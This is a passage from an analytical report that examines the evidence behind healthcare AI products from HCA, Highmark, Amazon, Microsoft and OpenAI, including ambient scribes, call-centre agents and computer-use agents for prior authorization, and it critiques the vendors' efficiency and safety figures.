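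The fall in safety reports is more encouraging because it concerns what happened, or nearly happened, to patients. Schlosser said many of the reports described near misses. But he gave no counts, and a fall from 10 reports to two would be far weaker evidence than a fall from 1,000 to 200. Staff also can't report a problem they don't notice, such as a test result that the new tool leaves out and the next nurse never learns about.

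HCA has not published a figure for time saved. It estimates that its nurses spend 10 million hours a year on handoffs, which works out to about 27 minutes per handoff. Saving five minutes on each would free about 1.8 million hours a year, but only if nurses didn't spend those minutes checking the draft.

A controlled study would be fairly easy to fit into the rollout. HCA has to introduce the tool to its remaining hospitals in stages anyway, so it could randomize the order and compare hospitals that have the tool with those still waiting. This would separate the tool's effect from that of other safety work at the same hospitals. Observers could time the handoffs and check them against the chart to count omissions that nobody reported.

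Schlosser does not expect the project to save much money soon. HCA funds it mainly for patient safety and pays for projects like it with the returns from others, such as supply chain software, that bring in money sooner.

### From smart glasses to a scribe in 67 hospitals

HCA's documentation project also began with Google's AI, but Google may have contributed little to its later results. In 2023, 75 emergency physicians in four hospitals tried smart glasses from Augmedix, according to HealthLeaders. Augmedix's software and Google's models turned the conversation with the patient into a draft note, which the physician corrected before it went into the EHR. The physicians said they were satisfied, but HCA was still collecting measurements that August, HIT Consultant reported.

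Augmedix launched an automated version for emergency departments in April 2024. Fox reported in *HCA deploys AI from Augmedix for acute care documentation in EDs* that clinicians in the HCA pilot said it shortened their charting time. Healthcare Innovation's *HCA Co-Developing Multi-Specialty, EHR-Agnostic Ambient AI Platform* reported that Commure then bought Augmedix and began developing an ambient scribe with HCA. HCA and Commure do not appear to have said whether the current scribe still uses Google's models.

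The scribe has spread much faster than Nurse Handoff. By May 2026 it was in 67 hospitals and drafted about 200,000 notes a month, and HCA planned to reach about 105 hospitals by the end of the year. Schlosser said doctors saved 60 to 90 minutes per 12-hour shift.

Commure's *How Health Systems Are Evaluating Ambient AI* (2026) reports savings of about eight minutes on each admission note, which records the patient's history and examination, and 2.7 minutes on each progress note. At those rates, a hospital doctor who wrote four admission notes and 14 progress notes in a shift would save about 70 minutes, which fits Schlosser's range. An HCA vice president's anecdotal figure of two to three hours a day is harder to reconcile with these numbers, because a doctor with four admission notes would need to write about 33 progress notes to save even two hours.

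Both sets of figures are based on HCA's internal data, and neither company has published how it measured the time or what it compared the doctors with. Both companies also have a financial interest, since Commure sells the scribe and HCA owns a small stake in Commure. The most reliable result is probably the share of notes that doctors signed within 24 hours, which rose from 67% to almost 90%. An EHR logs the time of each signature, so this measure doesn't have to depend on anyone's memory. But HCA may have pressed doctors to sign sooner for reasons unrelated to the scribe.

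Commure also reports an F1 accuracy score above 0.8 out of 1. F1 combines how much of the right information a note includes with how much of the note is right. If 50 facts from a visit belonged in the note and the draft made 45 statements, 40 of them correct, it would score 0.84 despite ten omissions and five errors. F1 gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing remark about the weather if both are on the list of facts, so a hospital also needs to know which errors occurred.

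HCA uses a second language model to look for invented statements, and staff review a sample of notes by hand. HCA could learn more by giving the scribe to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their EHR logs, including work after the shift, with those of doctors still waiting for it. Reviewers could also compare both groups' final notes with recordings of the visits.

Doctors' willingness to use the scribe matters as much as its accuracy. HCA reports 81% adoption among clinicians in its emergency departments. HCA's own staffing software, Timpani, reached 130 hospitals, but managers kept editing its schedules to resemble the ones they would have made themselves, which used up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

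### Highmark's Sidekick and the $27.9 million

Highmark's main Google project is Sidekick, an AI assistant that employees of its insurer and hospitals use to analyse data, draft documents and automate office tasks. By April 2025, more than 14,000 of Highmark's over 40,000 employees regularly used its internal AI tools and had sent them more than a million prompts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Google Cloud unveils tools to build multi-agent AI systems* (2025).

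Eleven months later the total had passed six million. Gupta's post of 5 March 2026, which promoted Google Cloud's work before the HIMSS conference, appears to be the first published source for both that figure and the $27.9 million. She wrote that 74 active uses of Sidekick, 31 more than a year earlier, had delivered "a calculated $27.9 million in AI-enabled value" in 2025. MedCity News' *CVS, Humana & More Are Turning to Google’s AI Models* rounded this to nearly $28 million and attributed it to productivity gains and improved efficiency. Highmark supplied the number in both cases, so the MedCity News article does not independently confirm it.

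Neither Highmark nor Google appears to have disclosed the calculation. Companies often multiply the time they think a tool saves by what employees cost. If Sidekick handled five million prompts in a year and an employee's time cost $50 an hour, each prompt would have to save just under seven minutes to produce $27.9 million. At three minutes, the value would be $12.5 million. (The hourly cost and the yearly total are assumptions.)

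A prompt that drafts a letter could plausibly save seven minutes, but an employee who asks for five corrections sends six prompts and gets one letter. The time saved is also worth money only if Highmark spends less on staff or gets more work done. It is unclear whether Highmark subtracted what it paid for the software and for building the 74 uses.

Highmark could test the estimate by giving a new Sidekick feature to randomly selected teams and then comparing all teams' finished cases, mistakes and overtime. If a team with the feature felt faster but finished no more cases, that would show the estimate was too high.

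Some features suit such a test better than others. One drafts research protocols and consent forms for AHN's ethics board, so Highmark could count the hours until approval and the corrections the board requires. Another simulates an audience to replace slow surveys and focus groups. That saves time, but Highmark would have to ask real members the same questions to check the simulated answers.

Highmark has also worked on agents for software development, its call centre and prior authorization, but does not appear to have published separate results for them. Richard Clarke, its chief data and analytics officer, said in 2025 that invented answers and cost were proving to be smaller barriers than people had feared. He said that access to older systems still needed work, and that each organisation would have to decide how much it was ready to let agents do on its behalf.

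### One owner on both sides of an approval

When an AHN doctor asks Highmark's insurer to approve treatment, the same parent company pays for the work on both sides. This can justify improvements that neither side would pay for alone. Suppose the insurer could read AHN's laboratory results directly instead of asking for them. Setting this up and maintaining it might take the insurer 2,000 staff hours and save the hospitals 5,000. A separate insurer would have little reason to do this, but Highmark would save 3,000 hours overall.

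Highmark can also follow a request from the doctor's first draft to the final decision. If its insurer often denies requests because a test is missing, Highmark can change the hospital's skill, the insurer's skill or the policy itself. If the hospital and insurer were separate companies, they would have to negotiate over which of them should change.

Highmark already has a way to exchange data with hospitals it doesn't own. In 2024 it put Epic's Payer Platform, which lets payers and providers share patient data, on Google Cloud. HIT Consultant reported that the platform replaces some phone calls and faxes. According to Hospital Management, more than half of Highmark's seven million members were attributed to providers that use Epic, so much of the technology could work with other hospitals too.

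The incentives are harder to reproduce. When Highmark's insurer approves a scan at AHN, most of the payment stays within the group, whereas payment for a scan at an outside hospital leaves it. An independent hospital may also hesitate to let an insurer read its charts freely, because the insurer could use what it finds to refuse payment. A higher approval rate at AHN would therefore be weak evidence of how the same agent would perform for, say, Northwell and an unrelated insurer.

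Highmark could measure how much ownership matters by introducing the agent at AHN clinics and willing outside clinics in random order, then comparing waiting times, first denials and staff hours for the same treatments. If both groups improved equally, other companies could expect similar results. Shared ownership would probably explain much of the improvement if it occurred only at AHN. Reviewers would also need to check a sample of decisions, since a clinic can get faster approvals because the insurer looks less closely.

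### Their plans for Gemini for healthcare

Highmark has been clearer than HCA about what it wants. Its president, Karen Hanlon, told Gioino that Highmark asked its clinicians a few years ago what it should fix after prior authorization. "Universally they said nothing else," she said, and they told Highmark to keep working on it. Hanlon becomes chief executive on 1 January 2027, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Karen Hanlon named Highmark's first female CEO* (2026), so prior authorization will probably remain a priority. Highmark does not appear to have announced how many clinics will use the agent, or a target for denials or waiting times.

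HCA does not appear to have described specific plans for the product, and it may also face a technical obstacle. It is moving its hospitals to the MEDITECH Expanse EHR and aims to finish by the end of 2028, according to AllMind AI's *HCA Healthcare, Inc. (HCA) Presents at Leerink Global Healthcare Conference 2026 Transcript* (2026), a summary of a talk to investors. Google has named the EHR vendors Epic, Oracle Health and NextGen, but apparently not MEDITECH. The agent might instead reach HCA's charts through the data store on Google Cloud, if HCA keeps that store current enough for clinical use.

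Insurance and billing work could be an easier start. HCA's finance chief, Michael Marks, said in 2025 that administrative uses of AI had shown "the shortest pathway to value", while clinical uses took longer because of the risk to patients. HCA is working with OpenAI rather than Google on its most ambitious clinical project, a set of AI agents that would coordinate scans, medicines and therapy across a whole hospital. Schlosser hoped to have something to pilot by the end of 2026.

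## Amazon Connect Health and Microsoft Dragon Copilot

Google adapted a general office agent to health care. Amazon started with software that hospitals already used to answer the phone, and Microsoft with software they already used to write notes. Both companies have since added tools that read patients' charts, so their products now overlap with Google's.

### Amazon's start in the call centre

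Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched the call-centre software Amazon Connect in March 2017, according to TechTarget's *AWS Unveils Amazon Connect Health*. Tens of thousands of businesses use it, and it handles more than 16 million interactions a day, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Connect Health*.

AWS released Amazon Connect Health, a health care version of Amazon Connect, on 5 March 2026. AWS called the product generally available, but its *Introducing Amazon Connect Health, Agentic AI Built for Healthcare* (2026) lists three of the five agents as previews. Only patient verification and the ambient scribe were generally available.

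On 17 November AWS moved the scheduling agent out of preview and added three more agents for phone calls, as Pennic (2026), in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*, reported. The product now has eight agents, five for callers and three for clinicians:

| Agent | Task | Status after the November release |
|---|---|---|
| Patient verification | Confirms who is calling | Generally available |
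| Appointment management | Books, moves and cancels visits | Generally available |
| Prescription management | Takes requests for refills and renewals | Generally available |
| Password reset | Sends a new link for the patient portal | Generally available |
| Information assistance | Answers questions about parking, opening hours and the like | Generally available |
| Patient insights | Summarises the chart before a visit | Preview |
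| Ambient documentation | Drafts the note from the conversation | Generally available |
| Medical coding | Suggests billing codes | Preview |

Hospitals can switch on the phone agents themselves, either in Amazon Connect or on their existing phone system. AWS offers the three clinical agents to developers, who build them into their own software for doctors. Veradigm, an EHR vendor, has built Amazon's scribe into its record system, so doctors using that system may use the scribe without dealing with Amazon.

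### One scheduling call

Suppose the woman with back pain rings her clinic at nine in the evening and asks to see her doctor after work next week. The agent first has to establish who she is. AWS's *Agent customization* sets out three checks in sequence:

1. her phone number or medical record number
2. her date of birth
3. her ZIP code or the last four digits of her Social Security number

The agent then looks for the patient's record in the EHR. If the clinic has set this up, it also checks that her insurance is active. It finds her doctor, asks which days and times suit her, and reads out currently open appointments. She picks one, and the agent books it and sends a confirmation, according to AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)*. For specialist visits, it follows the health system's own triage rules.

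A cautious clinic can instead set the agent to collect the woman's preferences, and a staff member makes the booking the next morning. Since November she has also been able to ask for a refill in the same call without proving her identity again.

Amazon's agent has limited write-back access. AWS's *Epic EHR integration* lists the functions a hospital must enable for verification and scheduling. They let the agent look up patients, insurance, clinicians and open slots, and book and cancel appointments. None of them changes a diagnosis, an allergy or a note. Staff can usually undo a wrong booking, but a wrongly cancelled visit to a cancer clinic could delay treatment if nobody notices.

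Permissions also differ from Google's, because Gemini for healthcare has the access rights of the employee using it. Callers aren't employees, so Amazon's software signs in to Epic through its own background account, which the hospital authorises to use all the listed functions. The identity checks therefore determine whose record the agent opens. A former husband might well know the woman's phone number, date of birth and ZIP code. He could try to impersonate her to the agent or to a human call-taker, but the human might notice that the voice was wrong.

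### Handing the caller to a person

The agent transfers a call when the caller asks for a person, sounds frustrated, raises a medical concern or wants something outside its tasks. Requests for controlled drugs and questions about medicines always go to a pharmacist, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health*. Hospitals can add their own rules.

In one example from AWS, a patient books a visit and then mentions that she needs an accessible examination room. The agent transfers her to a staff member, whose screen shows the appointment, the reason for the transfer and a summary of the conversation. The patient doesn't have to repeat herself, and the staff member can immediately arrange a mechanical lift.

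Medical concerns are harder, because the caller may not know that she has one. If the woman with back pain says she has lost feeling around her groin, the agent should transfer her at once, since the nerves at the base of her spine may be compressed and she may need surgery within hours. If she says only that her back is worse, an experienced nurse would ask about numbness. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's agents don't give clinical advice, and an agent that stays within its task may just offer her an appointment on Thursday at half past five. A human receptionist might do the same, so a fair test would compare the two on the same calls. AWS does not appear to have published such a test, or a count of urgent calls that the agent failed to transfer.

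Transfers also limit what a 24-hour service can do. Someone has to be there to take a call transferred at nine in the evening, so a hospital that used to close its phone lines at six will need either night staff or a nurse line.

AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*, which predate the November release, list English as the only supported language, so callers who do not speak English will probably need a person to help them, day or night.

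### UC San Diego Health's 630 hours

Amazon's main published case is UC San Diego Health, a California health system with 3.2 million patient interactions a year. Amazon reported in March that the software saved one minute per call there and moved 630 staff hours a week from checking identities to helping patients. That equals the hours of about 16 full-time employees.

The two savings, one minute per call and 630 hours a week, don't match if they cover all 3.2 million interactions a year. That is about 61,500 interactions a week, and saving a minute on each would save roughly 1,030 hours. At that rate, 630 hours corresponds to 37,800 calls a week, or 61% of the interactions.

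Amazon does not appear to have said which calls these are. According to a sponsored article in Healthcare Dive, the project was in the patient contact centre, where the software verified callers and routed them to the right team. The most likely explanation is that the 630 hours cover only calls that went through automatic verification. The remaining 39% could be calls that needed no identity check, abandoned calls, or contacts that were not phone calls. Alternatively, all 3.2 million may have been calls, with an average saving of 37 seconds that Amazon rounded up.

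Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Health Connect* (2026) describes the 3.2 million as patients. This is almost certainly an error, because that would be nearly the whole population of San Diego County. The article also calls the deployment a pilot, which is another reason to doubt that it covered every call.

Calls lasted four minutes on average, Kayser reports, so saving a minute is a large reduction for staff. Callers may not save as much time, because they still have to answer the identity questions, which software now asks.

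The health system also reported that 30% fewer callers hung up before getting through, and 60% fewer in some departments. Amazon didn't publish the original hang-up rate or the period it compared. UC San Diego also introduced automatic routing and live dashboards as part of the same effort, and either could have shortened the queue.

The price supports Amazon's case better than the hours do. AWS charges 15 cents for each verification conversation, whether or not it succeeds, according to *Amazon Connect Health Pricing*. The hospital therefore pays $9 for each hour of staff time saved if a conversation saves a minute, or about $15 if it saves 37 seconds. Both are probably less than a call-centre employee in California costs per hour, although the hospital also has to pay for the phone system and for connecting it to the EHR.

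All of this evidence concerns verification. Amazon first published the figures when its scheduling agent was still a preview, and an AWS spokesperson gave Kayser the same 630 hours in November. Temple Health in Philadelphia went live in June and also reports on verification, with thousands of calls a week. Neither customer's published results include how many callers get the right appointment without help or how many later have to change it, and a hospital that wants the agent to book appointments would need to know both.

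### From dictation to Dragon Copilot

Microsoft entered the market for medical note-taking software by buying Nuance, a speech recognition company, for about $19.7 billion in 2022. Many doctors already dictated their notes with Nuance's Dragon software, and Nuance also sold an ambient scribe called DAX. In March 2025 Microsoft combined the two products in Dragon Copilot.

A scribe writes a note from the doctor's conversation with the patient, whereas dictation software types a note the doctor composes aloud. Scribes from different companies follow broadly similar steps, which AWS's FAQs describe for Amazon's version. The microphone in a laptop or phone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into text and identifies who is speaking. A language model then drafts the note under the headings of the doctor's template and links each statement to the point in the conversation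 it came from. The doctor corrects and approves the draft.

A scribe can capture facts that aren't in the chart. If the woman with back pain tells her doctor that she takes supermarket ibuprofen, the scribe can put it in the note. But it can only work with what people say. If she flinches when the doctor presses on her spine, the draft will leave that out unless the doctor says it aloud. A scribe can also misinterpret speech, for example by listing naproxen as a current medicine when a patient says she "was on naproxen until the hospital stopped it".

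Microsoft's *Unify. Simplify. Scale* (2026) describes several other features related to the note. The software can record a conversation in any of 58 languages and write the note in the country's main language. A doctor can place the cursor on a sentence and ask for more detail about what the patient said. The software also drafts referral letters and suggests more specific diagnosis codes.

Another tool starts a new note from an old one. This saves typing when a patient has a long, stable history, but it could carry a mistake from visit to visit. If the clinic's last note still listed the woman as taking naproxen, the new draft might begin with the same error, and someone would have to correct it during the conversation.

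For nurses in the United States, Dragon Copilot turns bedside conversation into entries for flowsheets, the grids that took up 31% of a nurse's shift in one log study. These entries are meant for the chart, so Dragon Copilot comes closer to writing in the record than Google's read-only agent does. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the physician's version as integrated with EHRs but does not name the vendors or explain how much a nurse must approve before an entry is saved. That approval matters for a blood pressure reading, which a doctor may act on within minutes.

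### Work data and outside agents

At the HIMSS conference in March 2026, Microsoft added two features that bring Dragon Copilot close to Google's idea of a healthcare agent. With the first, clinicians can use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, inside Dragon Copilot to search e-mails, files, meetings and chats, provided their hospital pays for both products. The specialist planning the woman's injection could ask for the clinic's policy on blood thinners and see it beside her medicine list, even if the policy exists only as a document that a colleague e-mailed in June.

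The obvious danger is that the assistant will rely on an outdated document. A hospital's files may hold three versions of the same policy, and if the assistant finds the wrong one, it will give bad advice even though the source it cites is real.

The second addition lets hospitals buy other companies' apps and agents through Microsoft's online marketplace and use them within Dragon Copilot. One supplier, Humata Health, works on prior authorization. Another, Regard, searches the patient's data for diagnoses the doctor may have missed. Sentara Health, a health system, is combining Regard with the scribe, and Sentara's chief health information officer hopes to catch relevant conditions in real time. Microsoft also aims for better "revenue integrity", which means billing fully and correctly for the care given. Optum is both a supplier and one of Google's launch customers, so large health companies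 evidently don't feel they have to choose one platform.

More than 100,000 clinicians used Dragon Copilot by early 2026. It was available in nine countries, while the version for radiologists was still in preview in the United States. Ortiz reported in *Microsoft Health VPs talk AI development, research at NYC briefing* that over 600 health systems had adopted the scribe within 18 months. These figures show that many hospitals have bought it, but they don't measure how often the average clinician uses it.

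At the same briefing in February, Microsoft said its tools saved up to seven minutes per use, enough for a provider to see five more patients a day. Five extra 20-minute visits would take 100 minutes, so a doctor would have to save the full seven minutes more than 14 times a day, and the extra visits would need notes too. Few doctors are likely to gain that much time, since seven minutes is the top of Microsoft's range.

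### What trials of scribes have found

Ambient scribes are the best-measured product in this market because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or work as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and used EHR logs to compare how long physicians spent in their notes.

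| Group | Share of visits with the scribe | Change in note time against usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAX Copilot | 33.5% | 1.7% less | 9.4% less to 5.9% more |
| Nabla | 29.5% | 9.5% less | 17.2% less to 1.8% less |

Physicians in the large study of Epic logs spent 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of appointments, so a 9.5% cut would save them 13 minutes. The result for DAX Copilot is compatible with a similar saving, no effect, or eight extra minutes of work. It is hard to reconcile with a saving of seven minutes per use.

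The trial doesn't prove that Nabla is better than DAX Copilot, because the two intervals overlap widely. Its results are also averages over all visits, including the two-thirds in which physicians didn't use the scribe. If the scribe had no effect on those visits, the saving per use must have been larger than the average. But physicians chose when to use it, perhaps for the long conversations where it helped most, so nobody can calculate the saving if they used it at every visit.

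Physicians with either scribe reported somewhat less burnout and a lighter workload than the control group. They knew which group they were in, and people given a new tool they wanted may rate their week more favorably. The physicians also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested Abridge, the scribe that Northwell uses, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*. The 66 clinicians got the scribe in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Over 24 weeks, clinicians with the scribe spent less time on notes, and their scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Their sense of professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

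*Does AI-Powered Clinical Documentation Enhance Clinician Efficiency?* (Liu, Hetherington and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study without random assignment, compared 112 clinicians who used Microsoft's DAX Copilot with 103 who did not. It found that the scribe did not make the group as a whole more efficient.

In these studies, scribes seem to make documentation feel less exhausting, and some save some time. HCA's estimate of 60 to 90 minutes saved per shift is far above what the trial of DAX Copilot and Nabla found. This could be because HCA's doctors work in hospitals rather than outpatient clinics, because they use a newer product, or because the trial measured physicians in their first two months with the software. HCA could also be overestimating. Newer models may well write better drafts than those of 2024, but a doctor still has to read each draft, and a better model does not shorten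 that work.

An AI scribe can be worth its price even if it saves little time. Amazon charges $99 per user per month for up to 600 visits. For a primary care doctor with 250 visits a month, that is 40 cents per visit, or just under $5 per working day. If the doctor's time costs $150 an hour (an assumed figure), the scribe would pay for itself by saving about two minutes a day. EHR vendors who build Amazon's scribe into their software may charge their customers more. Microsoft's March announcement does not include a price for Dragon Copilot.

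### Where they compete with Google

Amazon's patient insights agent is the closest match to Google's skills for patient histories and visit preparation. It collects current conditions, medicines and allergies, lists what has changed since the last visit, and links each statement to its source. AWS says that reviewing a chart by hand takes eight to 12 minutes per patient, which adds up to at least two hours and 40 minutes for a doctor with 20 patients. Like Google's product, the agent is still in preview.

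Unlike Google's agent, Amazon's also lists earlier diagnoses that are "due for recapture". Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays insurers more for members with certain serious conditions, and a clinician has to document each condition again every year for it to count. Some providers share in those payments. A reminder that a patient has diabetes can improve her care and increase the provider's income. But a busy doctor may be tempted to confirm a diagnosis that no longer applies, because that takes one click, while checking takes several minutes. Amazon's agent shows when someone last assessed the condition and prompts the clinician to say whether it is still present. An audit could compare the confirmed diagnoses with laboratory results and treatments to see whether clinicians are checking.

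Amazon can access some records that Google may not be able to. It connects to Epic through a dedicated app, and to MEDITECH, Cerner (now Oracle Health) and others through partners. For a chain like HCA, which is moving to MEDITECH, this access could matter more than any difference between the models.

None of the five skills in Google's preview or its announced features answers patients' calls or drafts notes from a visit. Amazon's eight agents do not prepare prior authorization requests or review them for an insurer. A hospital could therefore use Amazon's phone agents, Microsoft's scribe and Google's agent together with little duplication, apart from the chart summaries.

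Getting chart summaries from several products could also confuse staff. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot can answer questions about a patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and medicines, so a doctor might get one medicine list from it and a slightly different one from Gemini for healthcare, with both citing the chart. A hospital would do better to pick one product for summaries and switch the feature off in the others.

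## OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare

OpenAI and Anthropic supply models that hospitals can choose inside Gemini for healthcare, and both sell their own products to hospitals. A hospital that picks Anthropic's model, Claude, in Google's product still uses Google's connectors, skills and controls, so test results for Claude in Anthropic's own product may not apply to Claude in Google's.

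### What OpenAI sells to hospitals

On 8 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of its chatbot for clinicians, administrators and researchers. It answers medical questions with citations to studies and guidelines, and it can read a hospital's policies in Microsoft SharePoint. Staff can share templates for discharge summaries, patient instructions and prior authorization letters. OpenAI (2026) named eight organisations already introducing it, including HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

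In September OpenAI added its connection to Epic. A hospital administrator has to set it up, and each user then signs in with their own Epic account, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. As with Google's connectors, staff see only the charts they could open anyway. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Epic noted OpenAI had built the link with freely available FHIR interfaces. Other companies can presumably do the same.

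OpenAI made its largest expansion of the product on 16 November, at the HLTH health technology conference. It introduced computer-use agents, which operate software by clicking and typing on screen, and added more than 20 plugins, which link the chatbot to other companies' software or data. It also improved the product's clinical search, which picks its own sources for each question. A hospital can restrict the search to certain groups of staff.

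*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) lists 21 of the plugins. Availity and Stedi exchange insurance transactions with payers, Turquoise supplies price data, and UpToDate is a clinical reference that many doctors use. Judging by names such as Notable Integration Specs, a few others offer documentation for developers rather than data for clinicians, so the number of plugins is a poor guide to how much of a hospital's work the product can do.

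Hospitals buy ChatGPT for Healthcare under an enterprise contract with a shared pool of credits, which all users draw on for advanced features. OpenAI sets no cap per user, so one department running agents all day could use up credits the rest of the hospital needs.

### From a patient's message to an MRI request

Connectors need a programming interface to connect to, and many payers' portals offer only a website. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) uses this problem as its main example, following a case from a patient's message to an MRI authorization request. A computer-use agent can move between the patient's record and the payer's portal as an employee would.

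The woman with back pain could be such a patient (the details here are invented). She writes to her doctor through the patient portal that the pain now reaches her foot and that physiotherapy hasn't helped. The doctor reads the message, decides that she needs an MRI and gives the rest of the job to the agent:

1. The agent opens her chart in the EHR and looks for her diagnosis, her symptoms and the dates of her physiotherapy.
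2. It opens the payer's portal, selects her plan and enters her member number and the code for the scan.
3. It answers the portal's questions and attaches the notes that support the answers.
4. It stops before the final button, and a nurse checks the form and submits it.

The agent repeats a loop many times for each of these steps. The model receives a screenshot and chooses one action, such as clicking a certain point or typing text. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to check whether the page changed as intended.

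A portal's form may allow only a yes or no answer to whether a patient has completed six weeks of physiotherapy, when her chart shows four weeks at one clinic and mentions an earlier course at another. The agent could explain this in a letter, but in the portal it has to choose an answer, and the nurse will see only a ticked box unless the agent also reports how it chose.

### Clicking through screens compared with connectors

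Computer use clearly works with more systems than Google's agent, which can read only those that have a connector. An agent that can read a screen can in principle use any program that staff can use, including an old scheduling system whose vendor no longer exists. The 2027 FHIR interfaces will shrink this advantage for prior authorization, except for the drugs and employer plans they don't cover.

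Connectors are usually more reliable than an agent filling in a portal on screen, because they need fewer steps. If a form takes 30 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only 74% of forms correctly, assuming it never notices a mistake. Three connector calls with the same accuracy would succeed 97% of the time, and the screen agent would need 99.9% accuracy per action to match that. Real agents do better than this estimate, since they can often see an error message and try again. They can't recover from a mistake that produces no message, such as choosing the left knee instead of the right from a menu.

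A portal might also move a button or show a pop-up about holiday opening hours. Older automation software follows a fixed script and often stops when this happens. A model that interprets an image of the screen can usually find the button again, which is the main reason computer use has become practical.

Connectors and screen agents can both leave a good audit trail, but a connector's is simpler. Each connector call leaves a log line with the patient, the data requested and the time. A screen agent leaves a long series of clicks, which a reviewer may need screenshots to understand. If the agent works under a nurse's login, the EHR's own log may record everything it does under her name. OpenAI lets organisations keep audit logs of what agents do, but a hospital would also be wise to give each agent its own account where its EHR allows that.

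The agents differ more in the damage they could do. Google's agent is read-only, so its mistakes stay in a summary or a draft until a person acts on them. OpenAI's Epic plugin is also read-only, but a computer-use agent can type into any field that its account can edit. If two charts are open, it could enter one patient's details in the other's record. It could also send a message or submit a form that staff can't easily take back.

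Hospitals can set which programs the agents may use and which actions need approval. Approving every click would take longer than doing the job by hand, but with a single approval at the end, the nurse would have to find any mistake among 30 actions. Requiring approval before the agent sends, signs, submits or deletes something seems a sensible compromise. A hospital could enforce part of this rule in the EHR by letting the agent's account save drafts but not sign them.

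Individual clinicians can also use the agents through ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free to those eligible in the US. They can sign up even if their employer already uses the hospital product, according to TechTarget. These accounts don't include the Epic plugin, but a doctor might try to use an agent on the hospital's EHR screens instead, so hospitals need a rule about that in advance.

### What the 99% safety figure measures

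Two of OpenAI's evaluations have almost the same headline number. In September, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers from connected charts, and in November they rated on-screen work by GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models.

| Test | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from charts, 27 clinical uses | 4,363 ratings | 99.1% safe |
| Medication history and safety review, one of the 27 | 284 tasks | 97.9% safe |
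| Answers from Medicare's coverage data | One of five public sources tested | 93.2% with "good" or better accuracy |
| Inbox work by computer use | 325 tasks | 99% safe |
| Helpfulness of the inbox work | 646 physician assessments | 93% "very" or "extremely" helpful |

The weakest result in the chart evaluation was for medication review, a task where the product could help a hospital a lot. Of the 284 reviews, 97.9% were safe and about six were unsafe. In a separate test, also published in September, physicians rated the accuracy of hundreds of answers based on five public data sources. Answers based on Medicare's coverage data did worst, with about one in 15 falling short of good accuracy, which matters for authorization requests. Answers based on DailyMed, which holds official drug labels, did best at 98.6%.

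Physicians designed the inbox tasks for the November test to resemble messages that reach a clinic. In the example Pennic describes, the agent reads the notes and weight log for a child with a fracture, then drafts instructions for the caregiver on ibuprofen and cast care. It leaves the message unsent and a separate chart note unsigned, so a clinician must approve both.

Errors in this task can be hard to spot. A common ibuprofen dose for children is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a 20 kg child would get 200 mg. If the log gave the weight as 44 pounds and the model read it as kilograms, the draft would recommend 440 mg. The rest of the instructions would look normal. A doctor who remembered the child would probably notice the wrong dose, but one with 60 messages to clear might not.

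The 99% figure is for drafts produced in a simulation, before that check, so it doesn't measure the rate of harm to patients, which would depend on how many bad drafts clinicians caught. It also doesn't account for problems in real clinics, such as a login expiring halfway through a task or two siblings having nearly identical names.

The 99% figure also does not cover OpenAI's own MRI example, because OpenAI measured it on inbox tasks and tested standardised administrative work separately. A hospital that wants an agent to fill in payers' portals needs to know what share of forms the agent completes with every field correct.

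With 325 tasks, 99% means two to four were unsafe. If it was three, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.7%, at 95% confidence. A health system that gave the agent 1,000 such messages a day could expect about two to 27 unsafe drafts daily, even if its messages were no harder than OpenAI's.

Pennic also describes the 99% as a share of the model's actions, which would be a much weaker result. If each task took 20 actions, 1% of the 6,500 actions would be 65 unsafe actions, which could affect up to a fifth of the tasks. The headline figure refers to tasks, so the 99% is probably a share of tasks, but a buyer should ask which measure was used.

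A draft can also be safe without saving any work, such as a reply that tells every parent to ring the clinic. The helpfulness ratings address this. About two physicians seem to have assessed each task, since there were 646 assessments for 325 tasks. Roughly 45 assessments fell below "very helpful", which is encouraging for long tasks of this kind. Pennic calls the reviewers independent, but OpenAI ran the evaluation and chose which results to publish.

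OpenAI's third measure was cost, which it measured for both GPT-6 Astra and a second model, GPT-6 Luna. It ran both at maximum reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model work through a problem at length before acting. More reasoning usually costs more and takes longer, but a hospital that chose a lower setting to save money could not assume it would still get 99%.

The price of running the model may not be the largest cost anyway. An authorization request takes about 20 minutes by hand, or $10 of staff time at $30 an hour. Suppose an agent costs $1 per request, a nurse checks the result in four minutes and one request in ten has to be done again by hand. The average cost is then $4. If checking takes 12 minutes and three in ten fail, it is $10, and the hospital has saved nothing. (All these prices and rates are invented, apart from the 20 minutes.)

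### What partners are testing and what hospitals already use

OpenAI named four partners for its computer-use agents: the insurer Cigna Healthcare, CVS Health, and the scribe companies Abridge and Ambience. The work covers authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes the work as testing, so the partnerships are not evidence that the agents already work in routine care.

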